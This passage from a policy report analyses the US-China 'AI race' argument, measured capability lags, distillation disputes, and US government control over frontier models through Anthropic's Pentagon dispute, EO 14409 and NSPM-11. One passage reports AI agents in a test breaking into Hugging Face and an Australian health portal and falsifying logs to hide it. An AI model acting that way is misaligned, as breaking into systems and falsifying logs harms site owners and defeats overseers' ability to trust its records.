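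A government may prefer that both countries hold back, while its leading AI company earns more if both race. The company often knows more than the government about what its models can do and how close its foreign competitors are. It can then influence the two estimates that the government's decision depends on, which are how harmful it would be to be left behind and how likely the rival is to hold back.

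## The argument from the fear of being left behind

A government that has estimated how harmful it would be to fall behind, and how likely its rival is to hold back, still has to choose a policy. The reasoning that leads from those estimates to a particular measure is the race argument. It has four premises:

1. A rival is close enough to overtake us.
2. Coming second would have a large and lasting cost.
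3. The rival will not hold back if we do.
4. The proposed measure preserves our lead.

The conclusion is that we should take the measure, even if it is expensive or dangerous.

Politicians seldom state all four premises. In his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, President Trump asserts only that coming second is harmful. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation makes sense only if China is close, would carry on whatever the United States did, and could not quickly copy or steal the result.

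The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if all four are true, they establish only that the measure has a benefit, which a government must still weigh against the measure's dangers.

### One fear, opposite policies

Two officials can share the same fear of China and recommend opposite policies. One wants American companies to sell their best models everywhere as fast as possible, so that the world builds on American technology and the revenue pays for the next model. The other wants to keep those models from foreigners, so that no rival can use them or learn from them. Both believe that China is close behind, that second place would be terrible and that China won't stop, but they disagree about whether selling models abroad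 strengthens or weakens the American lead.

| Measure | How it could preserve the lead | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Release models worldwide, fast | Foreign users come to depend on them, and sales pay for research | Rivals copy the models' abilities, or attackers use them |
| Deny foreigners access | Rivals cannot use or copy the strongest models | Customers leave, and rivals build their own |
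| Relax safety rules at home | Developers move faster | A serious accident sets the leader back |
| Slow down together | Everyone keeps their place while safeguards improve | One side cheats without the others noticing |

Trump drew two of these conclusions from the same lead after his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. A country can both keep developing the technology and refuse to share it, but each policy needs its own evidence, which the size of the lead doesn't provide.

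The claims about the rival are the frightening part of the argument, but they are the same whatever policy is proposed. A measure's success depends on mundane matters such as customers, copying and enforcement. Proving that China is close and determined is therefore not enough alone to justify any particular measure.

### How close the rival is

Analysts usually express the gap in months. They take a follower's model released on date *D*, find the earliest date *T* on which a leading developer had a model that scored at least as well, and subtract:

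lag = *D* − *T*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to a general index of AI ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) was Claude Fable 5, with 60. The lag shows how long ago the leaders stood where the follower stands now, but not how far they have moved since.

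The most careful estimate for cyber capability comes from a July 2026 study by Britain's AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

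AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models of its time. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made little effort to get the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

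The followers were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the best model.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones in general ability since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 151.6 (confidence interval 148.4 to 159.3), and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (155.4 to 165.8). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, each for a single skill. In September open-weight models were about 7 months behind closed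 ones at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. On 16 October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
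| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, while Epoch AI's general figures show no such trend. The difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be closer to eight. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often rely on outside hosting companies, some of which run open models badly.

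AISI's July result is also limited because the closed models that the Chinese ones matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce that jump. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that they did not reproduce it quickly. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet at attacking software but still well behind the leading American models.

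The same lag in months leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if followers improve along the same curve, a leader that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2<sup>4/4.7</sup> to 2<sup>7/4.7</sup>). With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1.8. A follower whose lag stays constant never overtakes the leader, so the race argument needs evidence that the lag is shrinking towards zero.

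None of these studies directly measures the distance between the United States and China. American companies also publish some open-weight models, but the Chinese ones happened to be the best. The studies also compare only released models, so they would miss a stronger model kept inside a Chinese company or ministry, or an unreleased American one.

Trump's own estimate is longer than any in the table. After the September summit he claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. His figure fits badly with his refusal to slow down, because a longer lead leaves the United States more room for caution. If a country pauses for six months while its rival carries on at full speed, it loses about six months of its lead. That could erase a lead of 4 to 7 months, but it would only reduce an 18-month lead to about a year.

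### The missile gap

The United States has been badly wrong about a rival's strength before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

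American spy satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 missile launchers, and historians now think the number ready for use was even smaller. The United States was ahead. Earlier analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and had too little evidence of actual production. The highest figures came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own.

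The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles helped to produce an arms race, and the build-up continued after the belief was corrected. Kennedy's government went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

The gap in AI is much easier to check than the missile gap was, since anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. The tests confirm that Chinese developers are months behind rather than decades. The comparison with the missile gap fits better for models that companies and governments keep private, because outsiders can't test them. The missile gap is also a reason to prefer estimates from people who gain nothing from a high estimate.

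### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A developer can use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own large model. Washington accuses Chinese developers of using it to imitate American systems. Beijing calls the accusation baseless and says distillation is standard industry practice, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian report based on the South China Morning Post.

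One of those defences denies the charge, and the other says there is nothing wrong with the method. A technique that is normal when a company uses it on its own model can still break the rules when the company uses it on a competitor's. Settling whether a particular Chinese developer did this would require records of who sent which requests to the American model. The American companies making the accusations hold those records.

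If Chinese developers depend on distilling the outputs of American models, they can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, because they still need those models to learn from. Their dependence would justify restricting access, but it would not be a good reason to fear losing the lead. If they don't depend on distillation, the fear of being overtaken is more reasonable, but cutting off American outputs would do little to slow them.

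The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at attacking software. This is plausible because American developers block many requests for exploits, so a company copying their models would find few exploits in the outputs it collects. Safeguards meant to stop criminals would then also protect the American lead. This is a guess about one model, and Moonshot AI may have had other priorities.

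### What second place would cost

The race argument holds only if coming second does lasting harm. A country can recover from selling fewer subscriptions, or from finding software flaws a few months after a rival does. The usual case for lasting harm starts from an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems improves the next, ever faster, and whoever enters that process first would pull away from everyone else.

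In the previous example, capability doubled every 4.7 months, so a country with a six-month lead was about 2.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable (2<sup>6</sup>). Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that the leader could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer work as a deterrent.

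Others doubt both steps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Sceptics also point out that even a brilliant design has to be procured and manufactured before it changes the balance of power, so a 64-fold gain in what a model can do on a computer does not mean that a state will find 64 times as many submarines.

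The measured lags also count against the claim that falling behind would mean permanent defeat. The evidence that China is close is also evidence that followers catch up within months, and the United States presumably would too if it were behind. That could change if the future differs sharply from the present, as it would in an intelligence explosion, though that remains a forecast.

Cyber capability has spread quickly so far. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Any state can download a model of this kind, so a state without the best model is not helpless. But a state that leads by only months can still do lasting damage, because in that time it can break into a rival's network and steal secrets or leave a hidden way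 back in.

A state that is behind could also try to sabotage the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state's bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage by its rivals. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the computers that train the model and go as far as bombing data centres. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither can expect to win by a sudden push for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

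If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the race argument is weaker for two reasons. The state in second place has less to fear, because it can stop the leader from making its advantage permanent, and trying to come first is more dangerous, because success gives rivals a reason to attack.

The threat of sabotage may not be credible, however. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and physical strikes on a nuclear-armed country would be extremely risky. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. The deterrent would therefore be weakest early on, when sabotage would be most useful, because the lagging state would not yet be sure whether an intelligence explosion was under way.

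### Whether the rival would hold back

Trump stated the race argument unusually directly in November 2026, when CBS interviewed him three days after his party's heavy defeat in the midterm elections (CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails. But he opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", he said (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*).

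He also said that China has no guardrails, though in September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). China has in fact regulated generative AI services for the public since 2023, but its rules are mostly about content and are not evidence that it would delay a powerful cyber model.

Xi's public language is more cautious. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, as DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. He did not offer to slow its development. Analysts expected competition over AI, chips and rare earths to limit any agreements to symbolic ones.

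Each government has suspected the other of using concerns about AI safety against it. At the two countries' first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September and said people attacking AI were playing into the hands of others, possibly including China.

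Trump's government at first showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China. Claude Mythos Preview made falling behind look more dangerous, but the Los Angeles Times reports that alarm over the model in both capitals also made Trump's government more interested in talks, and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before his visit to Beijing in May.

They have since reached two understandings on AI. The table compares them with one from the Biden years.

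| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries by both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Written summaries by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will always take part in military decisions that involve AI | Spoken account by the US Treasury secretary |

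The Washington agreement is brief. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The two governments' accounts differ even on vocabulary. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept the name "China-US AI Dialogue".

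The channel is needed. In July, during a test, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power station, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and a government that expected sabotage would be especially likely to assume an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

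Neither government has published the details that would make the channel work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

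The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. China's public summary mentioned neither the testing nor the human-judgement work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit began, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what would happen after an alert.

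Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Lima commitment was firmer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time that the American text spelled it out and an official Chinese summary echoed it.

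None of these agreements limits what either country may build, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Still, the record doesn't prove that China would race if the United States held back, because the United States has not offered any restraint for China to respond to. China has not offered any either, so both governments can go on believing the worst about each other without finding out whether they are right. The planned exchange on testing could matter if it gave each side some evidence of how cautious the other is.

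### How companies use the argument

AI companies reason about their competitors in much the same way. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that stops alone may achieve nothing if an equally capable but less careful competitor carries on. But if two companies are level and both follow Anthropic's rule, neither pauses, however dangerous their models are, because neither has a significant lead. A company well ahead could pause until its lead ran out. The rule therefore allows caution mainly when competition is weak, but *Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams described earlier, suggests that the pressure to cut safety is greatest when competition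 is close.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to ease the competition in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's change of policy in February, because a company can refuse to stop alone and still prefer that everyone slow down. Players in the assurance game have the same preferences. Evaluators inside each company would help because they could tell its competitors whether it was really slowing down.

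Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026). In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall et al.).

The strongest objection to Amodei's plan is that if only American companies slowed down, their lead of 4 to 7 months over China could disappear within half a year. Global cooperation is supposed to prevent that, but the companies have less control over this step than any other, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to report accidents. The plan also benefits the companies that are already ahead, since an agreed pace would make it harder for others to pass them. That doesn't make the plan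 wrong, but it is a reason to want evaluators whom the leading companies neither choose nor pay.

Meta's own leaders do not all agree. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. On 22 November he published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a vastly superhuman AI, and urging researchers to depart from the "default path" (VOA). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

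Researchers have begun to study technology companies as promoters of the race narrative. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues, treats these companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the US-China "AI race". Nvidia and Anthropic both warn about losing to China, but each recommends the policy that suits its own business. Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, has argued that selling them to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which competes with those developers and sells no chips, has called for tighter export controls.

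## How a government turns a private model into a national asset

Technology companies promote the policies that suit them, but since April 2026 the US government has gained a growing say in what happens to their strongest models, without having to buy the companies. A national asset here is a model that a private company owns but whose use, distribution or release a government directs for reasons of national power or security.

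### Five powers over a model

A state can hold five powers over a model that it does not own:

- using the model for its own work, such as intelligence or network defence
- seeing the model before other customers do
- deciding who else may have it
- setting the terms of military use, including whether the developer may forbid some uses
- stopping the model's release, or having it withdrawn

A state can have any of these without the others. Britain's AISI sees some models before release but cannot block them, and any paying customer can use a model but has no say in who else uses it. Between February and July 2026, the US government exercised or claimed all five through contracts, private requests and emergency orders.

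Governments also have older, more formal ways to control private technology. A government that owns a model can do anything with it, including copying the weights and retraining it. Compulsory production orders are narrower. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. Governments can also use secrecy laws to stop information from spreading. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office forbid an inventor to publish, and the Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret no matter who discovers it. Congress has passed no such law for AI models.

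| Power | Ownership | Production order | Secrecy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Full | The state's order comes first | None |
| Seeing it first | Full | None | Partial: officials screen patent applications |
| Deciding who else gets it | Full | Partial: the state can ration scarce supply | Full, for whatever the law covers |
| Setting military terms | Full | Disputed | None |
| Stopping release | Full | None directly | Full, for whatever the law covers |

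A company whose model becomes a national asset still holds the weights, earns the revenue and pays to run the servers. A government with only hosted access depends on that company every day. This dependence was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and the terms of military use

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026, the department and Claude's developer, Anthropic, disagreed over the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and mass surveillance inside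 the United States.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own contracts and from its contractors' work for it. The government had normally reserved it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's evidence for them "slim".

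Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
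| Position in November | Court order blocks the designation | Designation in force, Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and she called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's speech was legally protected but thought the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not the speech.

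The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. The majority did not require malice by Anthropic, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the statute as requiring it and dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

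Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the court's reasoning weak. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which almost every software supplier can do. The firm asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk.

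The ruling establishes that the defence secretary may act on a plausible worry about the limits a supplier sets, so it is poor evidence that Claude endangers soldiers. It also gives the state a good deal of power over the terms of military use.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the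 executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open at the end of November.

The surviving designation is narrower than the original ban. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its own dealings with the company.

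On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. A ban on all weapons development would make Claude useless to most defence contractors, not just affect the few that work on fully autonomous weapons.

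### The NSA and the 70 organisations

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, went on using Anthropic's technology. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported in April that the agency was among the government users of Mythos. CNBC also reported that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities.

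His distinction has some merit. Searching for flaws in networks involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, so the NSA could use Mythos without breaking Anthropic's terms. But the legal case against the company was that it might manipulate its software, which would be at least as dangerous inside an intelligence agency. The government seems to have been more concerned about Anthropic's conditions than its reliability.

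In late April the White House also tried to influence who else could use the model. Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. An administration official, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, said the White House opposed the plan because more users meant more opportunities for misuse, and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's work.

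The two reasons call for different remedies. Better vetting would reduce the danger of misuse, a real concern after outsiders got into the model on its first day, but it would not relieve a shortage of servers. When servers are short, a government that wants to keep its priority has to keep others out or wait for more capacity, and those kept out may include defenders who need the model to fix their own software. A production order would have given the government the same priority openly, through a document that Congress or a court could examine.

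The objection did not last. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. The April episode is therefore better evidence of the White House's wishes than of its power to enforce them.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump turned these improvised interventions into a procedure on the same day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, told agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work as follows:

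1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capability. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the head of CISA, the civilian agency that protects federal networks.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
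4. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The order does not define a covered model, leaving officials to set the threshold in secret. It mentions only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology. The 30 days come before release to hand-picked partners, which is earlier than many summaries suggest, so the public could wait considerably longer.

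A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump abandoned that draft before signing the shorter version.

"Voluntary" means that the order gives no agency the power to demand a model and sets no penalty for refusal. It also expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit. The administration had little choice. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly block a system without one.

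In return for access, agencies promise confidentiality and protection for the developer's intellectual property, and may share their test results "as appropriate". The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could bring developers new customers, but the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

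The tangible benefits for a developer are therefore modest, and the most valuable may be that the government is less likely to object to a release later. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

Lawyers who advise companies worry more about what happens to those that do join. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond, and that developers have little chance of contesting a decision based on a classified record. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency, the NSA, to judge commercial products. The NSA has the expertise, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that writes exploits.

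### Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

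With ordinary hosted access, the developer is always technically able to switch a model off. A contract can forbid this, but only a copy on the government's own computers removes the developer's ability to do it. The memorandum therefore brings the state closer to ownership than anything in the executive order does, though only for the systems the state buys.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it makes the Pentagon's position in its dispute with the company a general rule. If an agency still needs a banned company's model, its head can grant an exception of up to a year, for example for sharing threat intelligence or for "mission-critical applications", but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

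The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Anthropic had wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance even where the law permitted it, so the two positions differ where the law is permissive or unclear. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to revise its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

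Companies also benefit, because several agencies must form partnerships with willing developers to protect their models from theft and malicious distillation. The help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres. Agencies must also buy from several suppliers, which makes the military less dependent on any one company and makes it easier to drop a company that sets conditions.

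### The unpublished framework

The government's actions soon cast doubt on the promise of a voluntary system. Ten days after signing the order, it used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" and explained that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

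The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and would treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Because a progressive and a conservative organisation agree, the charge is less likely to be merely partisan.

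However, June's events show only how the administration behaved before it had a framework, so they don't reveal what the August framework contains. OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request, so it is unclear what would happen if one did. An orderly framework might even have made interventions rarer.

A developer facing a private request from the White House lacks the protections of a normal licensing system, which has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The developer also has little to challenge in court, because the government has issued no formal decision.

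By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). As a compromise on coverage, Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A foreign spy would learn hardly anything from the fact that the NSA examines very capable models.

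### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

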